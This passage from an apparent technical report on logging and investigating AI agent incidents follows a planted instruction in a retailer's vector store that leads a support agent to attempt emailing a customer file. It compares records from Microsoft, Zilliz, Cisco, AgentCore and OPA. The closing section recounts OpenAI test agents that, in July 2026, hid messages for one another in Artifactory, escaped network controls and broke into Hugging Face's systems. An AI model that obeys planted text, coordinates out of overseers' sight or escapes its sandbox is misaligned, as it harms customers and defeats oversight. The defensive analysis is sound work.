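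Either measure would also stop the agent's legitimate work and would leave the note in the vector store. The retailer has to delete the note before turning the agent back on, or the next similar complaint could set off the attack again. Mynavi News reports that in October Microsoft announced a more selective response called Dynamic Conditional Access. It could let the agent keep reading complaints but block it from sending anything, or require a person's approval for important actions.

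### Whether one suite is enough

The investigation shows that the main advantage of buying everything from Microsoft is that the analyst can trace a blocked email to a named employee, an agent and its owner without asking another company for logs. The licence also includes detections, whereas Elastic's team was still developing its own for Claude Code, and Defender can block an action as well as record it. Microsoft also groups related alerts from its products into one incident, with a graph of the accounts and systems involved.

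An analyst may need Defender for the agent's actions, Entra for its sign-ins, Purview for Copilot's audit records and the Microsoft 365 admin centre for the register, so Microsoft's description of the result as "comprehensive observability" from a central location is too generous. The ready-made detections also leave work for the SOC. Microsoft's *Configure Defender Advanced Hunting queries for agent activity* advises analysts to write their own searches for behaviour that has not triggered an alert, and rates the effort as medium.

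The suite can also fail without a visible error. If a company has bought Agent 365 but assigned no licences, an agent that sends its telemetry directly still receives a 200 status code, but Agent 365 discards the data. Microsoft therefore tells developers to wait about five minutes and check that the records have arrived in Defender. If a developer omits the span for the whole agent run, the remaining spans can reach `CloudAppEvents`, but the run will not appear in Defender's agent activity pages or the admin centre. For Copilot Studio agents, Microsoft warns that when the Microsoft 365 connector is off, Defender keeps blocking but shows no alerts or incidents.

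Changes to licences and table names create similar risks. On 1 July, existing Agent 365 blocking rules stopped working until customers recreated them on a new settings page. Microsoft also replaced the inventory table, so customers had to change the table name in their saved searches. The new table is `AgentsInfo` in Microsoft's schema but `AgentInfo` in its transition guide, so a customer who copied the name from the guide would have had to correct it.

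A customer that relies on one supplier also depends on that supplier to report accurately on its own products. *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (Redmond, 2025) reports that Microsoft has fixed past gaps in Copilot's audit records. Microsoft has also fixed gaps in Copilot Studio's administrative logs, although *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (Datadog, 2026) describes later inconsistencies that Microsoft could not reproduce. Datadog sells a competing product, but Microsoft confirmed the original problem. A separate record, such as the retailer's own gateway log, would make such gaps easier to notice.

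Coverage is weakest for agents that run on another company's platform. Microsoft's *Ignite 2026* (2026) announced a preview that adds agents from Amazon Bedrock, Google Gemini, Google Vertex AI and Anthropic's Claude to Defender's inventory and assesses their settings and permissions. The retailer could learn from an inventory entry that a Bedrock agent has too much access, but not what the agent did with a customer's file.

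The same limit applies when a Microsoft-managed agent calls an outside service. If the support agent asks a courier's agent to arrange a delivery, Defender can record the tool's name and the server's address, but the steps that follow are recorded in the courier's logs. Agent 365 accepts a `correlation.id` for tracing a request between services, but analysts can't search it in `CloudAppEvents`, and Microsoft's list of searchable fields has no trace ID. The retailer could send the courier its conversation ID instead, but this would help only if the courier recorded it.

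## Vector stores and retrieval: Cisco's reference deployment

Microsoft's tools can't trace the refused email to whoever wrote the planted note. An analyst needs records of searches in the retailer's vector store and of changes to its contents to do that.

### How retrieval works

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) gives a model text that it did not learn in training, such as yesterday's complaint. Before anyone asks a question, an ingestion program copies documents into the vector store. Suppose the retailer's program runs every night and collects new complaints, customer emails and policies.

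The program splits each document into passages, because a search that returned a whole handbook would fill the prompt with irrelevant text. It sends each passage to an embedding model, which turns the text into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors, even when they share few words, as in "the kettle leaks" and "water comes out of the base". The program then stores the vector with an identifier and usually the passage's text and some metadata, such as the source document and the date.

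When the employee asks for her summary, the runtime sends her request to the same embedding model and passes the resulting vector to the store. The store returns the passages whose vectors are nearest. Some systems then use a reranker, another model that reorders the passages and may drop some. The runtime puts the text of the remaining passages into the prompt.

### A search over three passages

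Suppose the complaints collection holds only three passages, and the embedding model produces only two numbers for each text. (Real models produce hundreds or thousands.) The employee's request has the vector (3, 4).

Cosine similarity is a common way to compare vectors. The store multiplies the two vectors' first numbers together, does the same with their second numbers, and adds the results. It then divides the sum by the product of the vectors' lengths. A vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers, so the request's length is √(9 + 16) = 5.

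| Passage | Identifier | Vector | Length | Sum of products | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The customer's complaint | 88213 | (8, 15) | 17 | 24 + 60 = 84 | 84 ÷ (5 × 17) = 0.988 |
| The planted note | 86455 | (5, 12) | 13 | 15 + 48 = 63 | 63 ÷ (5 × 13) = 0.969 |
| A complaint about a late sofa | 70318 | (12, −5) | 13 | 36 − 20 = 16 | 16 ÷ (5 × 13) = 0.246 |

If the runtime requests two passages, it receives the complaint and the note. The note scores almost as high as the complaint because most of it describes the same fault in the same product. One added sentence about emailing a file may barely change the note's vector. The score measures only how close a passage's subject is to the query's, so a high score is not evidence that the passage is safe.

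Milvus is an open-source vector store, and its main developer, Zilliz, sells a hosted version called Zilliz Cloud. Zilliz's *Access Log Reference* includes real entries from the hosted service's query log. In that format, the search above would leave an entry like this:

```
{
  "action": "Search",
  "cluster_id": "in01-retailer",
  "log_type": "ACCESS",
  "timestamp": 1794305646000,
  "user": "key-support-agent",
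  "params": {
    "collection": "complaints",
    "expr": "audience == 'support'",
    "nq": 1,
    "input_params": {"topk": "2"},
    "result_num": 2,
    "result_pks": [88213, 86455],
    "result_scores": [0.988, 0.969]
  }
}
```

The `user` field identifies the caller, `expr` contains the filter, and `topk` is the number of passages requested. The last two fields hold the returned passages' identifiers and scores. The timestamp is 10:14:06 on 10 November, one second before the runtime's first call to the model.

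### What the entry leaves out

The log entry doesn't contain the employee's question. Zilliz lists a field for the number of query vectors but none for the vectors themselves, and an analyst couldn't read the question from a vector of a thousand numbers anyway. The question has to come from the runtime or the gateway. So does the employee's name, because the entry identifies the caller by the support agent's shared key.

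An analyst has to look up the identifier 86455 in the store to find the passage it refers to. If the ingestion program did not save the name of the source document with the passage, the analyst can read the text but cannot tell which document it came from. The lookup can also fail because the collection has changed. A company that switches to a different embedding model has to recompute every vector, and if the rebuilt passages get new identifiers, old log entries will point to nothing or to the wrong text.

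Access rights are another gap. The complaints system may let only certain staff open a customer's file, but those restrictions do not apply to a copy in the vector store unless the ingestion program saves them as metadata and the runtime filters on them. An empty `expr` field could therefore mean any employee could read any customer's complaint through the agent. To judge whether this employee should have received a passage, the analyst needs to know who could open the source document on the day of the search.

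The entry also doesn't prove that the model received the note, because a reranker may have dropped it. The prompt in the gateway's log would show whether the note was included.

### Which logs cover searches and changes

Administrators can turn on an access log in open-source Milvus's configuration file. IBM's *Zilliz Milvus*, a guide to connecting this log to IBM's database monitoring product, gives a log format that records the user, the user's address, the method called, the collection, the filter, any error, a trace ID and the size of the response. The format has no fields for passage identifiers or scores, so an analyst could establish that the support agent had searched the complaints, but not that it had received the note.

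Zilliz Cloud has an access log for searches and an audit log for a wider range of actions. The access log can include passage identifiers and scores, but it does not cover insertions or deletions. According to Zilliz's *VectorDB Audit Logs Reference*, the audit log records insertions, deletions, searches and role changes, each with a user and a trace ID. The reference lists no specific field for the identifiers of inserted or returned passages.

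According to Zilliz's *VectorDB Audit Logs*, a customer cannot turn on both logs for the same cluster, so the retailer has to choose. The audit log is probably the better choice against planted text, because only the store can record a write by somebody who uses a stolen key to bypass the retailer's software. The runtime can record the returned identifiers itself, in OpenTelemetry's `gen_ai.retrieval.documents` field. The audit log costs extra and may slow the database, and both logs require an Enterprise plan.

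The access log can also be incomplete. Customers control its volume by setting a sample rate between 0 and 1, according to Zilliz's *Configure Access Logs*. If the rate is 0.1 and three other requests retrieved the note, the chance that the log contains none of them is 0.9³, or about 73%. The service may drop entries too, according to Zilliz's *Access Logs Overview*. A search of the log for 86455 could therefore return nothing even though other employees' requests had retrieved the note.

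The audit log of Pinecone, another hosted store, covers much less. According to Pinecone's *Configure audit logs*, it records only actions in the management and control plane, meaning administrative actions. *Security overview* lists logins, changes to members, and the creation or deletion of indexes, backups and API keys, but not searches or the insertion of passages. An analyst could see that somebody had created a new key in October, but not that they had used it to add a note. Pinecone also delivers the entries in batches about every 30 minutes, which would delay any alert.

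Other hosted services do offer logs of searches and writes. AWS's *Amazon OpenSearch Serverless now adds audit logs for data plane APIs* (2025) announced that CloudTrail could record search queries and index changes in OpenSearch Serverless, which can also store vectors. Customers can choose to log only writes, which would suit a company that can't afford to log every search. An agent usually reads from its store far more often than the ingestion program adds to it.

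### Tracing the planted note

Suppose the retailer kept every record it needed. With invented values, the history of the note would look like this:

| Time | Source of the record | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 9 October, 21:40:12 | Complaints form | Complaint C-55102, with the sender's email and network addresses |
| 10 October, 02:00:31 | Ingestion program | C-55102 stored as passage 86455 |
| 10 October, 02:00:31 | Vector store | Insertion into `complaints` by `key-ingest` |
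| 10 November, 10:14:06 | Vector store | Search by `key-support-agent`, which returned 88213 and 86455 |
| 10 November, 10:14:11 | Policy engine | Email to an outside address refused |

The analyst starts with the refusal at the bottom and traces it to the search, using the trace ID if the store recorded the runtime's ID and the time if it did not. From the search, the analyst identifies two passages, reads them, and finds the instruction in 86455.

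The store's record of the insertion shows only `key-ingest`, because the ingestion program wrote every passage that night. An analyst with no other record might suspect the program or somebody with access to its key. The program's log links the passage to complaint C-55102, and the complaints system links that complaint to a submission from the public form. The retailer may not be able to identify the person who submitted it, because anyone could have typed the email address and the network address may belong to a shared proxy.

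An intruder who wrote directly to the store would leave a different pattern, an insertion with no matching entry in the ingestion log. A SOC could check for such insertions every day without reading any passages. On Zilliz Cloud, the SOC would need the audit log, which may not identify the passages, so it would probably have to compare the times and numbers of insertions in the two logs.

In this example, the note stayed in the store for a month before anyone retrieved it. The gap could be much longer, because the note is retrieved only when an employee asks about the right product. If the SOC deletes store logs after 30 days, the record of the insertion will be gone by the time the policy engine blocks the email. Saving the complaint number and ingestion date as metadata on the passage keeps that information for as long as the passage exists. An intruder with write access could falsify the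 metadata, though, so a separate log is still useful.

In a white paper for customers, Elastic (2025) suggests monitoring the folders that hold source documents and database files, and using the operating system's audit records to identify who changed them. It also advises allowing only approved ingestion programs to write to the store. These measures would help against an intruder, but neither would have stopped the planted note, which came through the public form and the approved program. Elastic also proposes watching for a drop in answer quality, but this would probably have found nothing either, because the employee received an ordinary summary. The white paper gives no test results for these measures.

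Before deleting the note, the retailer should save a copy with the metadata as evidence. It also has to delete the note from the complaints system, or the ingestion program may copy it back the next time somebody rebuilds the collection.

### Cisco's two clusters

Cisco (2026) published a case study of a RAG system it built in a laboratory in Atlanta. Cisco sells many of the products in the design, including those of its subsidiary Splunk. It also did the testing and cites no outside check of the results.

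The system has two clusters, groups of servers that each run as one platform. Both use OpenShift, Red Hat's version of Kubernetes, which runs programs in units called pods and moves them between servers. One cluster holds the Milvus store and Nvidia's services for running models. The other runs Cisco AI Defense, a product that inspects prompts and answers. Using separate clusters prevents AI Defense's models from competing for the processors used to answer users.

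A user's request goes through AI Defense first. An embedding model turns it into a vector, Milvus returns passages, a reranker orders them, and an LLM writes the answer, which goes back through AI Defense. Cisco also monitors the pods with products from its Isovalent business. Cilium controls which pods can connect to each other, and Hubble records the connections. Tetragon works in the kernel, the core of the operating system, and records program starts and selected file operations.

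If the retailer ran its support agent on this system, the records would probably contain little about the planted note.

| Step | Product | Record | Evidence of the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request arrives | AI Defense | Verdict on the prompt, by default only if blocked | None, since the request is harmless |
| Milvus searches | Milvus | Performance figures | None |
| Pods connect | Hubble | Source, destination and the policy that applied | A routine connection to Milvus |
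| Programs run | Tetragon | Processes and file operations | None, since the note starts no new program |
| The model answers | Nvidia's model services | Token counts and response times | None |
| The answer returns | AI Defense | Verdict on the answer, by default only if blocked | A blocked answer, if AI Defense recognises the email as unsafe |

Performance figures go to Splunk Observability Cloud, which engineers use. Logs and security events go to Splunk Enterprise, where a SOC can run detection rules. Cisco also collects the ordinary output of the pods in the RAG cluster, but it does not describe turning on Milvus's access log. An analyst with only the records in the case study could not find out which passages a request had retrieved.

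AI Defense also does not inspect retrieved text, because it checks the user's prompt before the system adds the passages. Cisco acknowledges that a poisoned document therefore reaches the model unchecked. The filter on the retailer's own gateway at least received the note, because the runtime had already added it to the prompt.

### How Cisco links the records

The OpenTelemetry Collector looks up each record's source network address and adds the names of the pod, its namespace (a named group of pods) and its server to the record. Because the programs don't supply these names, a misconfigured program can't supply the wrong one. An analyst can then use the pod's name and the time to match records between the two Splunk products.

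This link identifies the program but not the request, because one pod may serve many employees at once. A trace ID would separate their requests, but Cisco did not add OpenTelemetry instrumentation to the applications, so the system has no traces.

Splunk's detection rules add risk points to the source of each suspicious event and raise a finding when the total passes a threshold. In Cisco's example, a user collects 10 points for a login from a new location, 25 for unusual access to a secret, 30 for blocked prompt injections and 50 for reading an abnormal number of database records. The total of 115 exceeds the threshold of 100. Cisco warns that if the gateway does not pass on the original user, every event will carry the gateway's address and the totals will be useless. With the planted note, identifying the correct user would still be misleading, because the employee who asked for a summary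 would receive the points for the blocked answer.

### What Cisco tested and what it only described

Cisco reports nine results from four tests of live inspection, and eight were passes. AI Defense allowed harmless prompts, blocked prompt injections sent by the user and blocked an unsafe answer. It failed to flag a message containing a password and text shaped like an API key, because its detectors covered personal data such as Social Security numbers but not credentials. None of the tests put a malicious document in Milvus, and nine results are too few to give a useful detection or false alarm rate.

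Splunk received between 130,000 and 160,000 Tetragon and Hubble events a day from the RAG cluster, and eight of the eleven Cisco detection rules produced risk events. Over 90 days, most findings came from rules about processes, such as a shell starting in a pod. The one rule for AI Defense fired seven times. Since nobody investigated most of the findings, it is unclear how many were attacks. The numbers also cover mainly one cluster, because Splunk lacked the capacity to take all the logs from both.

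Other parts of the design remain untested. Cisco writes that applications cannot bypass inspection because Cilium blocks any direct connection to a model, but it had not completed the test in which a pod attempts one. Its description of inspection as "an enforced property" therefore goes further than the evidence. Cisco also installed the outer firewall without configuring it, and did not capture outgoing traffic to confirm that prompts stayed on the premises. It discloses all of these limits, which makes the case study more useful.

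Cisco plans to inspect prompts after the system adds the retrieved passages, and to check documents before they enter the store. A check at ingestion could have stopped the planted note a month before anyone retrieved it, if the filter recognised the instruction. Cisco also recommends instrumenting applications with OpenTelemetry, which it considers little work for a large benefit. It does not mention a query log for Milvus in its plans. A company that copies the design would have to turn that log on and check whether it includes passage identifiers, or have its application record them.

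## Tool calls and the policy decisions about them

A vector store's log can show that the planted note reached the runtime, but an analyst needs the agent's tool call records to find out what it did next. Those records can be ambiguous. An entry such as `send_email: success` might mean that the model asked for an email, that a rule allowed it, that the email function ran without an error, or that a message left the company.

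### Four facts about one action

An investigator has to establish each of these facts separately, because a different product usually records each one.

| Fact | In the support example | Product that records it |
|---|---|---|
| The model requested the action | The reply contained a call to `send_email` | Agent runtime, or a model gateway that captures text |
| The policy engine authorised it | No, a rule refused it | Policy engine |
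| The runtime or tool server executed it | No, the email function never ran | Tool server, or the runtime for tools it runs itself |
| It had an effect | No, nothing left the company | The target system, here the mail server |

The four records don't always match, and a mismatch can be more informative than any single entry.

| Request | Decision | Execution | Effect | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
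| Yes | Refused | No | No | The rule worked |
| Yes | Allowed | No | No | The tool server crashed, or somebody cancelled the task |
| Yes | Allowed | Success | No | The mail server queued the message and later failed to deliver it |
| Yes | Allowed | Error | Yes | The action worked but the reply got lost, so a retry may repeat it |
| Yes | Refused | Success | Yes | The policy engine was only logging, or the tool server ignored its answer |
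| Yes | No record | Success | Yes | The call bypassed the policy engine, or the engine's log is incomplete |
| No record | No record | Success | Yes | Somebody called the tool server directly with a stolen key |

The last three rows need urgent review, but each could also have a mundane explanation. For example, an agent that checks its permission only once, at start-up, would produce the pattern in the sixth row all day. Before treating a gap as evidence of an attack, the analyst has to confirm that the relevant product was logging at the time.

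### A refusal that does not stop the call

The fifth row can occur in normal use of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a set of services for running agents. Its gateway forwards tool calls, and its policy feature checks each call against written rules. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) dates the feature's release to 3 March. Customers write the rules in Cedar, an open-source policy language, or describe them in English for the service to translate. They can connect the policy engine to the gateway in `ENFORCE` mode, which blocks forbidden calls, or in `LOG_ONLY` mode, which records the engine's decisions without enforcing them.

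Kanno (2025), in *Confirm policy determination results in LOG_ONLY mode of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy*, tested this mode in a preview version. The policy limited refunds paid by a test tool to $1,000. Kanno requested refunds of $500 and $2,000, and both succeeded. The gateway's ordinary log entries for the two requests differed only in their amounts, times and identifiers. The policy's decision to deny the $2,000 refund appeared only in the trace, in a span called `AgentCore.Policy.AuthorizeAction` with the decision `DENY` and the mode `LOG_ONLY`.

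That span's status was "OK" because the check ran without error. A SOC that searches only for failed spans would miss it, and tail sampling might discard it. A better rule matches spans that contain both `DENY` and `LOG_ONLY`. Such spans are expected during a trial, but if they are still arriving months later, somebody may have forgotten to turn on enforcement or turned it off.

AgentCore now has a second setting called `LOG_ONLY`. According to AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode*, a customer can apply it to a single policy while the others continue to block. The engine reports whether that policy would have changed the outcome, although this report may be incomplete. An analyst who reads "log only" in a ticket therefore has to ask which setting it refers to.

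The same ambiguity appears in *Observability in Agentic Networking*, a proposal from Kubernetes SIGs (working groups of the Kubernetes project) for tracing agents' calls through gateways. It adds fields for permission checks, which OpenTelemetry's conventions lack. In its example of a blocked `send_email` call, `event.action` is "deny" but `event.outcome` is "success" because the check itself worked. The agent's own span for the tool call has the status "OK", and only the gateway's spans show the error, so a search for failures in the agent's telemetry would miss the blocked call.

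### Decision records in Open Policy Agent and AgentCore

Open Policy Agent (OPA) is a general policy engine that isn't specific to AI. A program sends it a query as structured data, and OPA returns a decision based on rules that the company has written. The program that sent the query then has to enforce the decision. Open Policy Agent's *Decision Logs* describes the record that OPA can write for each decision, and this record is useful to compare with the span that Kanno found.

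| Item | OPA | AgentCore, in Kanno's test |
|---|---|---|
| Decision identifier | `decision_id`, which OPA also returns to the program that asked | No separate one, only request, trace and span IDs |
| Rule version | The revision of the policy bundle, and rule IDs if the rules have them | A list of the policies that determined the result, without versions |
| Input | Everything the program submitted | Absent from the span; the gateway's log has the tool arguments |
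| Result | The answer, such as `true` or `false` | `ALLOW` or `DENY`, a reason and the mode |
| Masking | Rules that erase or replace chosen fields | None needed in the span, which has no arguments |

OPA returns an identifier that the tool server can copy into its own log. An analyst can then use it to match an execution exactly to the decision that allowed it, without relying on timestamps.

The bundle revision identifies the set of rules in force, but the retailer can read those rules later only if it keeps its old bundles. If it does, an investigator can often replay the decision by submitting the same input to the same rules, which is rarely possible with the agent's decisions. OPA can also save the results of outside lookups that a rule made, such as a query about the employee's department, because those results may have changed since. It drops them when they make a record too large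 to upload.

AgentCore makes this harder because a policy keeps its ID when a customer changes its text, so the ID in a span doesn't establish which wording applied. The analyst also has to find out when the policy last changed, and AWS says an edit takes a few seconds to take effect. In Kanno's refund test, the list of determining policies was empty because AgentCore refuses any call that no policy permits, so there was no forbidding rule to list. The Kubernetes proposal handles this case by recording a rule called `default-deny`, marked as built-in behaviour.

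Both systems can hide sensitive values. With OPA, the company writes masking rules, and each record lists the fields that a rule erased or replaced, so an analyst can tell that a password was present even though the log no longer contains it. With AgentCore, whether values are hidden depends on the log. AWS's *AgentCore generated gateway observability data* includes sample entries with the tool's arguments and results in readable form. CloudTrail replaces both with "REDACTED", according to AWS's *Understanding Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway CloudTrail events*, but keeps details from the caller's access token. In the sample of a successful call, the main identity field is "anonymous", and the caller's identifier is among the token's claims.

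Neither system guarantees a record. A company can configure OPA to drop the records of selected decisions, and one example in the documentation drops the record of every request the rule allowed. This saves space but discards the record an investigator would need after a successful theft. OPA also drops records above a rate limit if the company sets one, so an attacker could keep a harmful request from being recorded by making an agent send thousands of harmless ones.

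AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* says CloudWatch, Amazon's monitoring service, logs every enforcement decision through "metrics and logs", but AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore generated observability data* lists only metrics and spans for policy. Viewing the spans requires a one-time set-up, and a metric counts refusals without identifying them. Kanno showed that the gateway's own log records an enforced refusal, but the customer must first choose where to store the log. CloudTrail's entries for tool calls are also off by default, and AWS charges extra for them.

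### The record of the refused email

Suppose the retailer uses OPA as its policy engine and has a masking rule that erases the body of every email. With invented values, the record of the refusal might look like this:

```
{
  "decision_id": "d-9b41c7",
  "trace_id": "7c1e4b90a2d8f3561b0e9d47c85fa213",
  "bundles": {"mail": {"revision": "2026-11-03.2"}},
  "path": "mail/send/allow",
  "input": {
    "user": "emp-2291",
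    "agent": "support-agent",
    "tool": "send_email",
    "to": "intake@outside.example",
    "attachment": {"name": "customer-4471.pdf",
                   "class": "customer-file"}
  },
  "erased": ["/input/body"],
  "result": false,
  "ids": ["no-customer-files-outside"],
  "requested_by": "10.0.4.17:51022",
  "timestamp": "2026-11-10T10:14:11Z"
}
```

An analyst can tell from this that the email was refused under a rule against sending customer files outside the company, and which revision of the rules applied. The address in `requested_by` belongs to the tool server. The employee's ID appears only because the tool server included it in its query, and OPA cannot check it. If the retailer had also erased `to` as personal data, the SOC would lose the address it most needs to search for. A masking rule could instead replace the address with its domain.

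The record doesn't prove that the tool server enforced the denial. To confirm that it did, the analyst has to check that the tool server has no entry for a completed `send_email` call and that the mail server has no matching message.

Now suppose the retailer had not yet written the rule. The theft would leave these records:

| Time | Product | Record | Fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:14:10 | Model gateway | Reply with a call to `send_email` and the outside address | Requested |
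| 10:14:11 | Policy engine | Decision `d-9b41c7`, result `true`, earlier revision of the rules | Authorised |
| 10:14:11 | Tool server | `send_email`, decision `d-9b41c7`, success, message ID `m-60318` | Executed |
| 10:14:11 | Mail server | Message `m-60318` queued | Effect pending |
| 10:14:13 | Mail server | Outside server accepted `m-60318` | Effect |

The tool server reports success as soon as the mail server accepts the message for sending. The model would therefore receive a success result two seconds before the email reached the outside server, and would receive the same result if delivery later failed. Only the final entry shows that the customer's file left the company, and it doesn't show whether anybody opened the file. The message ID connects the last three records. If the tool server didn't log it, the analyst would have to match them by time and recipient.

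### One entry for the whole action

*Clawed and Dangerous* proposes a log entry that would hold most of this in one place. In its sample entry, an agent reads a configuration file in a Python project.

| Part of the entry | Sample content |
|---|---|
| Session | User, session, model and platform version |
| Plan | Step 7, "Read pyproject.toml to check test framework configuration"; no changes to the plan so far |
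| Tool call | `read_file` on the server `fs-workspace`, the file's path and a hash of the arguments |
| Permission token | Scope checked, 2,847 seconds left before it expires |
| Data flow | Input from the trusted user; output passed on to step 8 |
| Policy decision | `allow` under version 1.2.0 of `workspace-fs-guard`, with a hash of the context |
| Outcome | Success after 12 milliseconds; 1,847 bytes, a hash of the output and no side effects |

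The plan and data flow fields would add the most to the support example. The employee asked for a summary, so a step to send an email would probably count as a change to the plan. The data flow label could show that the outside address came from retrieved text rather than from her. No other record in the retailer's system has a field for the address's source. But the label is difficult to produce because the runtime puts all five passages and the employee's request into one prompt. The paper takes its labels from CaMeL, a research design that keeps untrusted data apart from the instructions that control the agent. An ordinary agent lacks this separation, so it would have no reliable value to enter.

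A single entry also brings back the problem of merged facts. In another of the paper's examples, a manifest (a signed list of what a tool can do) already declares that `read_file` has no side effects. The "no side effects" in the log entry could therefore be a copy of the publisher's promise, and an investigator would still need the target system's record to confirm that the call had none.

The paper presents the entry as an illustration and warns against deploying it as is. None of the ten security benchmarks it reviews tests whether an agent's audit log is complete, which may be why nobody has settled on a better entry.

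### What a hash can prove

The sample entry uses hashes to keep private text out of the log, although it prints the file's path next to the hash of the arguments. Printing a path is harmless, but printing an email to a customer in the same way would put private text in the log.

If the policy engine and the tool server each log a hash of the email's arguments, matching hashes show that the tool server logged the same arguments that the policy engine checked. If the hashes differ, something may have changed the recipient after the check. A simpler explanation to rule out first is that the two systems wrote the same fields in a different order, which also changes the hash. A compromised tool server could also log the approved hash and send a different email, so the mail server's record is still better evidence of what was sent.

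A hash can also confirm a suspected leak. If the retailer finds a customer's file on a criminal website, the SOC can hash the file and search the log for a match. This works only for an exact copy. If the logged hash covers the recipient, the message and the attachment together, the SOC would need all three to compute the same hash.

A hash is much less useful without a candidate text to compare it against. If the decision record above contained only a hash of its input, the SOC would not know which address to block or which customer to warn.

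Short values are an exception, which weakens privacy. There are only a million six-digit customer numbers, so a laptop can hash them all in seconds and find the one that matches. An analyst could recover a masked customer number this way, but so could a thief who stole the log. Adding a secret key to the hash calculation stops the thief, provided the key isn't stored with the log.

Hashes therefore work best alongside a protected copy of the text. The Kubernetes proposal recommends using hashes to refer to prompts when an agent retries a task, and a shared trace ID to connect the attempts.

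### Tools that belong to another company

So far the retailer has owned the tool server and the mail system, so its SOC could read both logs. MCP makes it easy to connect an agent to a server that somebody else runs. *Clawed and Dangerous* points out that the tools then come from independent developers whom the user may have no reason to trust.

Suppose the support agent books a collection through a courier's MCP server. The retailer can record the model's request, the retailer's policy decision, the call it sent and the reply it received. The courier holds the records of what its server did and what resulted. A reply of "collection booked" is only the courier's report of what happened. An intruder who controls the courier's server could book the collection, return a normal reply and copy the customer's address elsewhere. Every record at the retailer would look correct, because the policy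 engine checked the call's arguments but could not observe what the server did with them.

A signed manifest would not prevent this, because it can prove who published the tool and that nobody has altered the description since, but not that the server does only what is described.

The retailer can make the courier's records easier to find. The Kubernetes proposal puts the trace ID in the header of each MCP request, so both companies could log the same identifier. It also passes on user and agent IDs, which can be disguised if necessary, and disguising them would be sensible when the recipient is another company. AgentCore's CloudTrail entries have a field called `downstreamRequestIds` for the target system's request ID. If the courier's server returns one, the retailer could quote it when asking what happened. These identifiers would help only if the courier had kept the log and was willing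 to search it.

Some effects can be checked from outside. The retailer could confirm the collection booking on the courier's public tracking page, but the page would not show whether anyone had copied an address.

### Actions first, or text first

A SOC with limited time must choose whether to look first at agents' actions or at their inputs and outputs. Assaraf of Coralogix argues in his interview with Help Net Security that the consequence of an action is the most important signal. His company compares tool calls, policy decisions and retries with later events such as incidents, reversed changes and corrections by staff. He wants a decision record kept outside the model that shows the policy applied, the evidence considered, any exception used and what happened next. He says accountability does not require access to the model's internal reasoning.

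Tool calls are more practical to monitor than text because there are fewer of them and an ordinary rule can check their fields for a customer file and an outside address. An attacker can endlessly reword the instructions planted in the model's input, but stealing the file by email still requires a recipient. The policy engine can also refuse the call before the email is sent, whereas an alert about suspicious text may arrive afterward.

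Levine and colleagues found at Datadog that application logs could contain an agent's final call without the prompt, retrieved text or tool result that led to it. Policy engines also lack this context. According to AWS, a Cedar rule in AgentCore can check the tool's input and, with a content filter, its output. It can't check the passages that led the model to choose those arguments. AgentCore's newer rules can also depend on earlier actions in the session, for instance by requiring an approval before a transfer, so a record of the current call alone may no longer explain the decision.

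Levine and colleagues also recommend recording three identities for each action: the person or service that started the work, the agent that requested the action, and the account that the receiving system accepted. For the refused email, these would be the employee, the support agent, and the account the tool server uses. All three would be accurate, but the analyst could not trace the email to the planted note from them.

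Both companies sell monitoring, and neither gives test results for its approach. Their positions are also closer than they appear, since Assaraf's record would include the evidence behind a decision, and Levine and colleagues want the receiving system to enforce its own permissions. The retailer should probably raise alerts on actions and keep the text, under tighter access, for the investigation that follows. Those alerts would miss an action that no rule forbids. If the note had told the agent to leave a safety warning out of the summary, there would have been no tool call to check, and the text would have been the only evidence.

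## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026: evidence split between companies

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. For days, neither company realised that the other was investigating the same events, so neither knew which company to ask for more evidence. OpenAI had records of the agents' reasoning and commands, while Hugging Face had logs of what happened on its servers. Some of the evidence that connected these records was on computers that belonged to neither company.

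### The intrusion in outline

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether an agent can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from helping with hacking, to measure their full ability. It intended the agents to work separately and without open internet access.

According to OpenAI's August technical report, some agents began leaving messages for one another in Artifactory, an internal service that supplied them with software packages. They got past the network controls and found Hugging Face credentials that had leaked online. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran commands on 41 of the workers that process datasets at Hugging Face and downloaded four private code repositories.

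*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the summary of Hugging Face's own timeline. Hugging Face found that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, which seemed to hold challenges and solutions from ExploitGym and a similar benchmark. The timeline covers four and a half days from 9 July. The agents were inside Hugging Face for about two and a half days, according to *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East).

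### Three alerts at OpenAI

OpenAI had warning signs well before its agents reached Hugging Face. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed forbidden internet access. OpenAI's report doesn't describe any response. OpenAI's monitoring then produced three alerts.

| Date | Alert | What responders found | What they decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A port sweep in the research network | ExploitGym agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other systems | The evaluation did not have to stop |
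| 5 July | A monitoring alert after Artifactory went down | An unauthorised user, plugins that could run commands, and changed settings | Artifactory had an administrator-level compromise, so they took it offline and rebuilt it |
| 19 July | Unusual identity-related calls from Artifactory's roles | A link to an ExploitGym run, but at first none to Hugging Face | The ExploitGym runs had to stop |

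A port sweep checks many network ports for services that accept connections. Intruders use it to find their next target, but so would an agent doing a hacking exercise, which may be why the first alert seemed tolerable. The responders knew about both the message board and the use of Artifactory to reach other systems, and judged what the agents were doing acceptable. Agents had obtained administrator rights over Artifactory the day before.

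The second alert came after the agents sent Artifactory so much traffic that it stopped working late on 4 July. This time the responders recognised a serious compromise. They revoked the agents' credentials, preserved the old system's storage, blocked the flaw and reported it to Artifactory's developer. Evaluations of hacking ability resumed on 7 July.

OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not realize at the time that the message board existed or understand what it meant. But responders had identified the board eight days earlier, and OpenAI doesn't explain why that finding didn't reach the leaders. The repair dealt with a compromised server, but the agents still had the same tasks and the same reasons to look for another way out. By 8 July they had reached the internet again and set up a new message board.

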